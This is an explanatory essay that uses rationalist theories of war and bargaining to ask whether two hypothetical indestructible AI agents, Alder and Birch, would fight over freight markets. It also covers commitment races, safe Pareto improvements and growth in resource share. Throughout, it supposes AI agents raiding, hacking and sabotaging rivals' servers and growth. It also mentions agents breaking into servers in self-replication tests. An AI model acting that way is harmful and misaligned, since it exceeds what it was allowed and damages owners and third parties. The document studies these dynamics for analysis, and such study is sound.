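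Baliga and colleagues show that better detective work, which usually helps the defender, can backfire. Suppose Birch retaliates whenever it is at least half sure who raided it. After each raid, the evidence gives a 60% chance that Alder did it and a 40% chance that criminals Birch cannot name did, so Birch always retaliates against Alder. Birch then buys better forensic tools, which raise the probability of Alder's guilt to 90% in half of all cases and lower it to 30% in the rest. Birch now makes fewer mistakes overall, but it stops retaliating in the weaker cases. A quarter of Alder's raids therefore go unpunished, and Alder has less to fear.

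Birch could avoid this by committing in advance to a rule for retaliation. The best rule in the model may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and it is toughest on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not always the ones who attack most. An attacker is easier to deter if its raids are easy to trace or if it responds strongly to a small increase in punishment. Birch might therefore concentrate its retaliation on a rival with a solvent owner and a business to protect, even if an ownerless agent raids Birch more often.

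Birch might also advertise its ability to retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker this way, even if the attacker cannot verify the claim and the defender cannot reliably trace attacks. But if the agents meet every week, a bluff would be tested many times.

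## If neither side can win, why would they fight at all?

Fighting uses up servers, money and time that Alder and Birch could have shared. They could agree in advance on whatever result a fight would produce, and keep what the fight would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. An explanation has to show why the rivals did not find a deal that both would have preferred, not just that nobody stopped them from fighting or that each side expected to gain.

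### The deal that beats fighting

Suppose Alder and Birch are competing for a market worth $100 million, and one of them could drive the other out of it. Alder has a 60% chance of winning, and the fight would cost each side $10 million. Fighting is then worth $50 million to Alder and $30 million to Birch, so both prefer any division that gives Alder between $50 million and $70 million. If *p* is Alder's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, both prefer a deal in which Alder's share *x* satisfies

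*p − a < x < p + b*

If neither side can win, a fight ends in stalemate. If the stalemate leaves each side with $40 million, any division that gives Alder between $40 million and $60 million is better for both than fighting.

| Case ($ million) | Fighting leaves Alder | Fighting leaves Birch | Destroyed | Alder's share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder has a 60% chance of winning | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 to 70 |
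| Stalemate | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 to 60 |
| Stalemate with heavy damage | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 to 90 |
| Stalemate with light damage | 49 | 49 | 2 | 49 to 51 |

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting equals the amount the fight would destroy. Indestructible rivals that can do each other little harm therefore have a narrow range of deals available, though they also lose little if they fail to reach one.

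In the ordinary stalemate, neither agent gains by starting a fight if each already has between $40 million and $60 million. But if Birch has only $30 million, it would gain by fighting, so Alder would do better to give it $10 million first.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side would rather have an even chance of everything than a certain half. It also leaves out wars in which the people who decide to fight don't suffer the losses. Alder could be in that position if it counts the contracts it wins but not the damage to the shipping group.

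### Hidden reserves

Rivals may fail to reach the deal because each has private information about itself and a reason to lie about it. Suppose a fight would leave Alder with 40. It would leave Birch with 40 if Birch has spare servers and 20 if it has none, and Alder does not know whether Birch has them.

If Alder offers Birch slightly more than 40, Birch accepts whether or not it has spare servers, and Alder keeps almost 60. If Alder offers slightly more than 20, Birch accepts only if it has no spares, and Alder keeps almost 80. If Birch does have spares, the two fight and Alder gets 40. If Alder thinks there is a 70% chance that Birch has no spares, the low offer gets Alder about 68 on average, compared with almost 60 from the high offer. Alder therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of a fight.

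Birch could announce that it has spare servers, but it would say the same if it had none. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that an announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war if the side making it loses nothing by doing so. Birch could convince Alder by showing it the servers, but Alder would then know where to strike.

Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated his side's chances at 50%. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing Japan's war plan might have ruined it.

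If both agents know they are indestructible, they can no longer disagree about who would destroy whom, but they could still go to war because they disagree about how much damage each can bear and for how long.

Uncertainty about an opponent's abilities and determination is less convincing as an explanation of chronic conflict. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's abilities and determination well. Alder and Birch would presumably learn too, although an agent that can rent more servers or switch to a new model within a week could quickly make its rival's knowledge outdated.

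### Promises that would not last

Two sides that hide nothing from each other may still reject a good deal because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and how much of it remains when neither side can be destroyed depends on what the deal requires them to promise.

Fearon's simplest case resembles Schelling's two gunfighters. Both gunfighters would rather live in peace than fight, but neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate, but indestructible rivals do not face this obstacle.

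A surprise raid could still be tempting if the agents are impatient or the raid is hard to trace. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and whoever raids first ends up with 55 and the victim with 25. Each agent would then need at least 55 to leave the other alone, so no division would satisfy both. If the first raider ended up with only 48, any division that gave each agent at least 48 would be safe.

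Promises can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose Birch earns 50 a year, but next year Alder will install a better model that lets it insist on 80, leaving Birch with 20. Alder would like to remove Birch's reason to attack now by promising not to use its new advantage, but once it has the advantage, it has no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

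In his model, fighting early solves the declining side's problem because the winner gets its preferred outcome in every later period. Birch cannot win such a victory over an indestructible Alder. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, make a more general objection. If two sides can make peace while the commitment problem remains, the problem cannot be what made them fight, and 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory for either side. To resolve a commitment problem, fighting must change the situation the two sides face afterward.

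A raid by Birch could do this by destroying the chips Alder needs for its new model. If the raid costs Birch 10 and delays the new model by a year, Birch earns 40 that year instead of 20. It faces the same choice the next year and may raid again. The result would be a chronic conflict with a clear purpose, even though neither side could win it. If Alder could replace the chips within a week, the raid would not be worth the cost. If Alder's lead would keep growing by itself, Birch would have a much stronger reason to raid.

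Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer that fighting can make peace possible by destroying what the two sides are fighting over. In their main example, each side starts with resources of 30, and they dispute a prize worth 12. A battle costs each side 1 and has an 18% chance of making one side collapse, in which case the other takes everything. A side that attacks by surprise cannot collapse in that battle.

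If neither side collapses first, they make peace after 12 battles. By then the total has shrunk from 72 to 48, too little to make a surprise attack worthwhile. If they split it equally, each gets 24, so both would have done better by giving up the prize at the start. A credible threat of a long war would have deterred surprise attacks earlier, but neither side would have believed such a threat, because both would want to settle at the next opportunity.

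This explanation depends on the chance that one side will collapse in battle. If neither side can, a surprise attack wins nothing and that reason for fighting disappears. In the models of arming, the sides go to war to escape the cost of staying armed, and that motive disappears too.

Another kind of commitment problem does remain. Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them, which can then demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it did not trust him to stop there, and the refusal led to war. Birch might refuse to give Alder access to a port's booking system if that access would also help Alder raid Birch. Fearon notes that this problem can cause war only when even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the balance of power, so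 Birch might avoid it by giving access to one terminal at a time.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Alder and Birch may both want the same exclusive contract with a port. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes like this one cause many wars, because one rival can pay the other to give up its claim, or they can draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem. Suppose the contract is worth 100 and a fight would leave each agent with 40. Tossing a coin for the contract is worth 50 on average to each, so both prefer that to fighting. But the loser of the toss gets nothing if it accepts the result, and it could still get 40 by fighting. Indestructibility makes this problem worse, because the loser can always fight on.

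The winner could solve the problem by paying the loser slightly more than 40. Paying in instalments that stop if the loser attacks would be safer, because a loser paid in full at once could keep the sum and fight anyway.

### Fighting with nothing to hide and nothing to gain

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) presents a model in which war can happen without any of these causes. The two sides know everything about each other, fighting only harms them, and they could have peace immediately if both expected it.

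Suppose Alder and Birch share a market that brings in 10 a week. They take turns proposing a permanent split. If the other agent accepts, the bargaining ends. If it refuses, each agent decides whether to attack that week, and then the one that refused makes the next proposal. If neither attacks, each gets 5 that week. Attacks leave both worse off, and either agent can hold the other down to 1.

If both expect peace, they agree on 5 each in the first week. But other expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose both expect Birch to attack whenever Alder refuses an offer, but expect no attack when Birch refuses one. If they never agree, Alder gets 1 in half the weeks and 5 in the other half, or 3 on average. Alder therefore accepts a permanent split that gives it about 3 and Birch about 7. Birch is willing to carry out the attacks because they would return to the even split if it didn't.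 If the roles are reversed, Alder gets about 7 and Birch about 3.

An agent can now keep fighting just to avoid ending up with only 3. Suppose both agents expect to fight for 20 weeks and then split the market evenly, and both expect that whichever stops early will get 3. If Alder offers an even split in the first week, Birch refuses because it now expects to get 7.

Suppose each agent earns 1 a week during the fighting and has a discount factor of 0.99 per week. Continuing to fight is then worth as much to Alder as a steady income of about 4.3 a week, while stopping first is worth only about 3. Both agents keep fighting, although each would have had 5 a week if they had settled at once. The final split doesn't have to be even, since any division that gives Alder between about 3 and 7 a week can follow a period of fighting.

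That range applies only if both agents are very patient and equally so. If Alder's discount factor is 0.99 and Birch's is 0.999, Alder can get between about 3 and 5.4, so Alder, the less patient agent, can do little better than an even split.

The range also narrows if the agents can do each other less harm. If neither can push the other below 4, the range is about 4.5 to 5.5. But the fighting can last more than 60 weeks in both versions, because the loss from continuing and the penalty for stopping first shrink together. Indestructible rivals that can do only mild damage could therefore fight just as long as more dangerous ones, while losing less.

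Slantchev illustrates the model with the Vietnam War, in which both sides believed that stopping early would give the other an advantage in negotiations. He also argues that wars often end when one side can no longer hurt the other. In August 1945, Japan still had more than two million armed men, but its leaders finally accepted that they could not inflict enough losses to get better terms. A war between Alder and Birch may rarely end this way, because each can rebuild its ability to hurt the other.

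The model assumes that once the agents accept a split, neither can break it. This rules out commitment problems and distinguishes the model from the repeated games in which either player can attack again at any time. If no court or owner enforced their settlement, Alder and Birch could start another fight after each truce.

In the model, fully informed rivals can fight, but the same assumptions also allow immediate peace. If Alder and Birch can see that they are about to waste 20 weeks, they have a strong reason to agree on the final split now. Leventoğlu and Slantchev later ruled out plans that both sides would want to renegotiate, which would exclude this fight. The fight can happen only if neither agent dares to suggest peace first. Slantchev thinks real leaders may hold back because an early offer could look like weakness.

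### Would sufficiently rational AI systems ever fight?

The argument that sufficiently rational AI systems would never fight relies on abilities that people lack. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two. AI systems could copy themselves and let a rival inspect the copies. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement.

Inspection would address the problem of hidden reserves. Alder and Birch could have their copies inspect each other and report only what is needed to reach a deal, so that neither learns where the other keeps its spare servers. A joint successor would address the problem of broken promises, because neither agent would control it afterwards. Two freight companies that used such a successor to divide the market between them would probably be forming an illegal cartel, but rival states might be able to build a joint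 successor.

Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might fail. Building a more transparent successor could take time, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall behind a rival that did not. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design successors, and they would then be not much better than people at avoiding war. Finally, some systems may be too complex to inspect. If Birch can learn how willing Alder is to fight only by simulating Alder in thousands of situations, Birch may never be sure.

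Alder and Birch are probably at the stage where lack of ability matters most. Current agents can break into servers, as the tests of self-replication showed. But a copy of Alder would be useful evidence only if Birch could predict what the copy would do and knew it matched the version Alder was running.

Inspection could also make a fight more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. Birch might likewise look inside Alder and find that no concession Birch could accept would satisfy it.

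Spite may also leave rational agents little room for a deal. Suppose each agent values a dollar lost by the other as much as 50 cents of its own. In the stalemate that leaves each with 40, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If each valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, only an even split would be as good as fighting for both. Clifton considers extreme spite unlikely but warns that training could encourage milder forms, for instance by rewarding agents for outscoring their opponents instead of for doing well.

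### Racing to commit

Better ways of making promises can also cause conflict, because an agent can use them to bind itself to a demand. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. The pressure to commit before a rival does is called a commitment race.

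Suppose Alder and Birch will split a market worth 100 evenly if neither commits. If only one commits to demanding 58, the other accepts 42. If both commit, they fight and end up with 40 each. Alder expects to gain by committing unless it thinks Birch is more than 80% likely to commit too. If a fight would destroy them both, Alder would hold back if it thought that was more than 16% likely. Being indestructible therefore makes a failed commitment race less disastrous but gives each agent more reason to enter one.

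Alder might try to avoid a clash by promising to drop its demand if Birch has made an incompatible one. But if Birch knows this, it can make a high demand and wait for Alder to give way, so Alder may prefer to commit unconditionally. Clifton suggests a series of fallback procedures, each used if the one before it ends in incompatible demands.

An agent might also refuse to find out what its rival has done. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), AI systems can close the channels that reveal each other's commitments. If Birch knows that Alder has done this, it gains nothing by committing early to influence Alder. But Birch can do the same, and then neither learns in time that their commitments conflict.

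Unlike Fearon's and Slantchev's models, this model doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium. It also doesn't assume that they predict each other correctly, so Alder and Birch could fight simply because each guessed wrong about what the other had committed to. More credible promises would not prevent this, since an agent may have to commit before it knows what its rival will do.

### Making failed bargaining less costly

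AI systems that cannot always agree might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the idea in 2022. One example is a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something harmless.

Another is what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a renegotiation program. Alder and Birch make the same demands they would have made without it. If the demands clash and both agents have such a program, each proposes an outcome less damaging than a fight. If the proposals match, they accept that outcome. They do not have to agree on what division is fair.

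In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when each agent would choose to take part. Under their conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. Suppose both agents demand 58 and a full fight would leave each with 10. An agent that gave in would have received 42, so the improved outcome must give each agent at least 42.

However, this could encourage higher demands. If Alder expects to get at least 42 even when both agents demand 58, it loses nothing by demanding 58. Birch might therefore take part only if the arrangement gives Alder no reason to ask for more. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled how to define this condition. It could require Alder's demand to be the same whether or not Birch takes part, or whether or not Alder expects Birch to take part.

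Like a badly designed improvement of this kind, indestructibility makes fighting less harmful to the agents, but nothing stops them from demanding more in response.

Other assumptions were still unresolved in 2026. The agents have to choose the same improvement, but Alder and Birch may each propose an outcome that favours itself. The 2024 result also depends on what the agents believe about each other, and on whether each can verify what the other would have done in situations that never arose. It is unclear how well the method works when one agent commits first. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

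The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid a system to change its values without human approval, but this would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone. The center's researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about these methods, even with plenty of background material.

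## Does the contest shift from survival to growth and resource share?

So far, Alder and Birch have bargained over a market of fixed size. But an AI agent can spend its earnings on more servers, which earn more money. If Alder does this slightly better than Birch, it could eventually make Birch irrelevant without deleting any of Birch's copies.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose the two agents start with equal resources and grow continuously, Alder at 10% a month and Birch at 8%. Alder's resource share is its fraction of all the compute, energy and wealth that the two hold. After *t* months it is

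*1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁰²ᵗ)*

Alder's share reaches 77% after five years and 92% after ten. The shares depend only on the gap between the two growth rates, so rates of 4% and 2% a month would produce the same result. Birch keeps growing even as its share falls. It doubles in size about every nine months, while Alder doubles about every seven. After five years, Birch has grown to 122 times its original size and Alder to 403 times.

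As Birch's share falls, it can deter fewer kinds of attack. Suppose Birch answers half of all attacks by destroying Alder's assets equal in value to half of Birch's resources, so that Alder's expected loss is a quarter of Birch's resources. This threat always deters a raid that would take a fifth of what Birch owns, because the gain and the expected loss are both proportional to Birch's resources. But Alder might instead attack to win disputed contracts worth a tenth of the two agents' combined resources. At first these contracts are worth a fifth of Birch's resources, so the threat is enough. After about 20 months they are worth more than a quarter, which is more than Alder expects to lose, so the threat no longer deters it.

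Diminishing returns can erase a lead. Suppose neither agent can profitably use more than 100 times its starting resources. Alder reaches this limit after 46 months, when it has 72% of the total. Birch gets there within another year, and the shares are equal again.

Running out of a shared resource can make a lead permanent instead. If the agents have taken all the available electricity after five years and each keeps its supply, their shares stay at 77% and 23%. From then on, each can get more electricity only from the other.

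Copying has an intermediate effect. If Birch learns Alder's methods after two years and then grows as fast as Alder, Alder's share stays at 62%. Birch would catch up only if copying required so many fewer resources than research that Birch could grow faster than Alder.

### When patience favours war

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argue in *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000) that an early advantage may be worth fighting for if it lasts. In their model, both sides know everything about each other and would do better in the short run by dividing the prize peacefully. But a side that does better today is also stronger tomorrow, so a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can become more likely the more both sides value the future.

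A permanent advantage for one side is a permanent disadvantage for the other, so two equal rivals can both expect to gain from a fight only if it also saves something. In the version that McBride and Skaperdas (2014) present in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, it saves the cost of arms, as war does in Fearon's model of arming. The two sides compete for a prize in every period and have to pay for arms even if they settle. A fight destroys part of one period's prize, but the loser can never challenge the winner again, so nobody needs arms afterwards. Let *c* be what the two sides together spend on arms per period, *D* what a fight destroys, and *δ* the discount factor. They fight if

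*cδ / (1 − δ) > D*

The left-hand side is the discounted cost of staying armed in all later periods. It grows without limit as *δ* approaches 1, so rivals who are patient enough always fight.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points a round, and each player paid a fee of 30 points that stood in for arms. The players chose only once whether to split the points or fight, knowing the chance that each round would lead to another. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points in that round and in any later ones. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked the winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round. The loser lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards.

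| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

When arms cost 60 a round and a fight destroys 30, the formula predicts fighting once the chance of another round exceeds one in three. Players did choose to fight more than twice as often in the second row as in the first. The further rise to 66% came from only one of the three sessions. Few pairs settled, because either player could start a fight alone.

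The result may depend on the fixed cost of fighting. *The Costs of Conflict*, which describes a follow-up experiment, argues that cooperation is more likely if better-armed sides also do more damage.

Unequal growth gives the slower side another reason to fight early, because its position is getting worse. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested a game in which one player's chance of winning a fight rose from 30% to 70% after the first round. That player offered a division of the prize, and the other could accept it or fight. Once players had some experience, they rejected 51% of first-round offers when the game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round, and 63% when it had a 70% chance. That difference could be random, but it was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the rejection rates were 45% and 61%.

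These findings reverse the usual result for repeated games, in which patience supports peace. In the usual game, Birch can still punish Alder after a raid, and a patient Alder gives more weight to that future punishment. In both experiments, the loser of a fight could never retaliate, so patience only increased the value placed on the prize. Whether patience supports peace therefore depends on whether a victory permanently weakens the loser's ability to fight back.

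### Can an indestructible rival lose for good?

An indestructible Birch can always come back, which seems to favour peace. An earlier model in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) partly supports this. In that model, a side may have to win several battles to eliminate its opponent, and each victory improves its chances in the next. Peace becomes more likely when total victory takes more battles, but it is never guaranteed, because total victory is the only way to stop paying for arms.

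Alder and Birch cannot achieve total victory, but a partial one might still be worthwhile. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the experiment, except that the loser survives in a weaker state and the two sides then spend 40 points a round on arms instead of 60. A fight still destroys 30 points, but it saves 20 in each round that the loser stays weak. Fighting is worthwhile if the loser never recovers and the discount factor is above 0.6, but not at any discount factor if the loser recovers after one round.

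Birch's recovery depends on how it pays for growth. A country whose construction plans continue after an attack can lose most of its compute and nearly return to its planned level within a few years. An agent that buys new servers with the income from its old ones loses income along with the servers. Suppose Alder and Birch start with equal resources, both grow at 8% a month, and a raid destroys half of Birch's resources. Birch returns to its former size in about nine months, but Alder has doubled by then. Birch's share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third and stays there because both grow at the same rate.

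So Birch can survive and still lose something permanently. But unlike the losers in the experiments, Birch can also retaliate, and a patient Alder has to weigh a lasting gain in share against lasting punishment.

### Slowing a rival instead of destroying it

If Alder grows faster than Birch, a single raid helps Birch only temporarily. Destroying half of Alder's resources sets Alder's lead back by 35 months, and Alder's share then continues to rise as before. Birch has to raid repeatedly to keep its own share from falling, so it has a motive for continual sabotage even though it can never win.

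Suppose either agent can reduce the other's growth by 3 percentage points a month through sabotage, but doing so reduces its own growth by 1 point. The table shows each agent's size after five years as a multiple of its original size.

| Who sabotages | Alder's monthly growth | Birch's monthly growth | Alder's size | Birch's size | Birch's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 8% | 403 | 122 | 23% |
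| Only Birch | 7% | 7% | 67 | 67 | 50% |
| Only Alder | 9% | 5% | 221 | 20 | 8% |
| Both | 6% | 4% | 37 | 11 | 23% |

If the agents care only about their shares, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage, and they end up with the same shares as in peace but less than a tenth of the resources. If they care only about how much they have, neither sabotages the other.

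Threats of retaliation are nearly useless between agents that care only about their share of resources. Birch would have 23% if both held back and 23% if both sabotaged from the start, so Alder's retaliation would leave Birch no worse off than if neither had attacked. If Alder takes a few months to respond, Birch even benefits, because it keeps some of the share it gained in the meantime. An agent that also cares about the amount it has is easier to deter, since mutual sabotage would leave it with far fewer resources.

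### When does share matter?

International relations scholars have long argued about whether states care about absolute gains (how much they get) or relative gains (how much more they get than others). Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, writes that neoliberal institutionalists assume states care mainly about absolute gains and emphasise the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists assume states care largely about relative gains and emphasise the prospects for conflict.

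Powell attributes the difference to the constraints states face rather than to what they want. The states in his model want only absolute gains. If states would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, a state that gains more from cooperation can use its advantage to attack its partner, so the partner has to worry about relative gains. If they would lose too much for war to be worthwhile, that worry disappears and cooperation becomes easier.

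By this reasoning, resource share should matter less when neither side can be destroyed, because Alder cannot use a larger share to conquer Birch. But Alder could still use its size to outbid Birch or break into Birch's accounts. Better defences would therefore reduce both Birch's losses from raids and its reasons to worry about Alder's growth.

How much share matters also depends on what an agent wants. An agent that has to deliver 10,000 containers by a deadline needs enough ships and servers, and a larger rival matters only if it gets in the way. An agent that wants to move as much freight as possible should welcome growth that leaves it with a smaller share of a much larger total. An agent whose owner rewards it for market share, or one that wants its rival to do badly, may prefer to sabotage the rival even if it also harms itself.

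Agents dividing something fixed cannot avoid the question of share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. The agreement created some goodwill, but India still had less of the disputed land than it wanted, and China kept what it had.

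A third rival makes sabotage less attractive. Suppose Cedar starts at the same size as the other two, grows at 8% a month and stays out of the fight. If Birch alone sabotages Alder for five years, Birch ends up with 26% of the total instead of 19%, while Cedar ends up with 48% instead of 19%. Birch and Cedar would both like Alder to be slowed down, but each would prefer the other to do it.

### Could one side outgrow everyone else?

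A country that leads in AI might dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, according to Forethought's self-described speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Its main argument is that once AI systems and robots can do all work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

In the essay's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy pulls further ahead even if both sides use the same methods. If Alder started with 60 units of resources and Birch with 40, Alder's share would rise from 60% to 67% by the time Alder doubled in size, and to 86% by the time it grew tenfold.

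The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. It would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow all of them combined. Forethought considers that share possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

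The essay treats copying as a more serious obstacle. In the twentieth century, China and Japan grew faster than the United States partly by adopting existing technology. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services to foreign factories, which would spread the technology further. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version (*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*) expects copying to become harder once AI systems replace human researchers, because there would be nobody left to bribe or recruit as a spy.

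A single company has less chance, though the essay does not rule it out. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might protect by sabotaging its competitors. It would then have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, around $400 trillion, before anyone caught up. Starting with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead, it would have to double its capital every month. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. Forethought has since come to consider faster doubling more plausible, because AI might advance well beyond human level before the company started building.

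Deterrence is poorly suited to preventing this. Alder can outgrow Birch without a raid, so Birch would have to threaten to punish growth itself. Like the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, this would give Alder little reason to stop if slowing down set it back as much as being sabotaged. Agreeing to grow more slowly may not work either. Binder argued in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that competition makes such restraint unstable.

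Birch could instead form a trading bloc with Cedar, but a bloc that outgrows its rivals may later split. In an example from Forethought, 51 of 100 people with equal resources join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc, although a shared ideology or a binding promise could hold it together.

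### Resources in space

Space could prolong the contest, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and it could also make the result permanent. Forethought points out that a country whose growth has reached the limits of technology would normally lose its lead as others caught up, but could keep it indefinitely if it had already claimed most of the solar system's energy. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy.

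*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever starts mining asteroids first would have a large advantage. Machines would turn the mined material into solar collectors, which would power more mining. In the post's model, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so if the first country invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

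A country could also slow a rival by placing its own collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the rival's. This sabotage would cut off the rival's energy without damaging its equipment. The rival could respond by building even closer, until the heat became too great.

Commenters questioned how long such a lead would last. One argued that no country with the necessary technology would let another start a year earlier. Another thought that radiation and the difficulty of sending power between planets would make permanent dominance by a single country unlikely.

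Today's rivalry in space is much smaller in scale. The Belfer Center's *New space race* describes American and Chinese competition over the Moon's south pole, which probably has large amounts of water ice. The rules for dividing such resources are unsettled. According to The Space Review, the debate over mining law is mainly between letting whoever arrives first take the minerals and treating them as the common heritage of humanity. The first rule would reward a lead in growth, while the second could limit how far a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

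## Have human rivals who could not eliminate each other kept their conflicts limited?

Growth may decide the contest between Alder and Birch in the long run, but until then they must coexist. Some states and armed groups have spent decades in a similar position, fighting occasionally without eliminating each other. Their history gives some idea of how long such conflicts last, what ends them, and what methods of harm the two sides leave unused.

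### Rivals that keep returning to conflict

One of the two main ways political scientists identify rival states is to count militarised disputes, incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz use this method. Under their original rule, an enduring rivalry has at least six disputes and lasts at least 20 years. Their book *War and Peace in International Rivalry* lists 1,166 rivalries since 1816, most of which involved only one or two disputes. It classes 63 of them, about 5%, as enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. In 2006, James Klein, Goertz and Diehl left out pairs of states with fewer than three disputes and counted 290 rivalries up to 2001.

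William Thompson and his colleagues instead define two states as rivals if each government sees the other as a competitor, a threat and an enemy. Two states can be rivals by this definition before they have had any disputes.

According to *Perceptions of Rivalry*, rivals account for about two-thirds of disputes between states by Diehl and Goertz's count, and about two-thirds of wars by the count of Thompson's group. The first figure is partly a result of definition, because Diehl and Goertz classify states as rivals based on their disputes. The second is more informative, although researchers may more readily conclude that two states had seen each other as enemies when they know a war followed.

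India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947. Other enduring rivalries have ended, and Goertz and Diehl found that a political shock, such as a world war or a change of regime, almost always came first. The American-Soviet rivalry faded after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy in the late 1980s. But shocks are common and most rivalries survive several, so a shock does not reliably predict peace. For Alder and Birch, a comparable shock might be a bankruptcy, a merger or a new law.

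### Why some civil wars last for decades

*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) compared 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Each killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. A quarter of the wars lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least 12 years. About 2.3 wars began each year but only 1.85 ended, so unfinished wars accumulated until 44 were under way in 1994.

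| Type of civil war | Number | Estimated median length | Estimated mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Wars against colonial empires | 13 | 4.7 years | 7.3 years |
| "Sons of the soil" wars | 21 | 23.2 years | 33.7 years |
| Rebels with income from contraband | 17 | 28.1 years | 48.2 years |
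| All civil wars | 128 | 7.1 years | 11.1 years |

In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority at the edge of a country fights over land or natural resources with settlers from the majority, or with the state that backs them. In contraband wars, the contraband is mostly drugs or diamonds. Some wars belong to more than one type. The longest average durations are projections, because 10 of the 17 contraband wars were still going on when the data ended.

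The sons-of-the-soil wars may have lasted partly because they were usually small. They involved few fighters and hardly threatened the capital, so eliminating the rebels would have taken more effort than it was worth to the government. Similarly, if Alder had only a few slow copies left on household devices, Birch might tolerate its raids rather than hunt the copies down.

Fearon thinks long wars continue partly because of a commitment problem. A weak government would like to promise the rebels a share of power in their region, but the rebels expect it to take that share back once it recovers.

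In his model, this can keep a war going even when neither side has any chance of winning. Suppose a region produces 100 a year. During a war the government gets 20 and the rebels 30, and the fighting destroys the other 50. Both sides have an annual discount factor of 0.9, and the rebels can start a war only when the government is weak.

| How often the government is weak | Rebels' yearly income during war | Can a peace deal last? |
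|---|---|---|
| One year in 50 | 30 | No |
| One year in 10 | 30 | Yes |
| One year in 50 | 10 | Yes |

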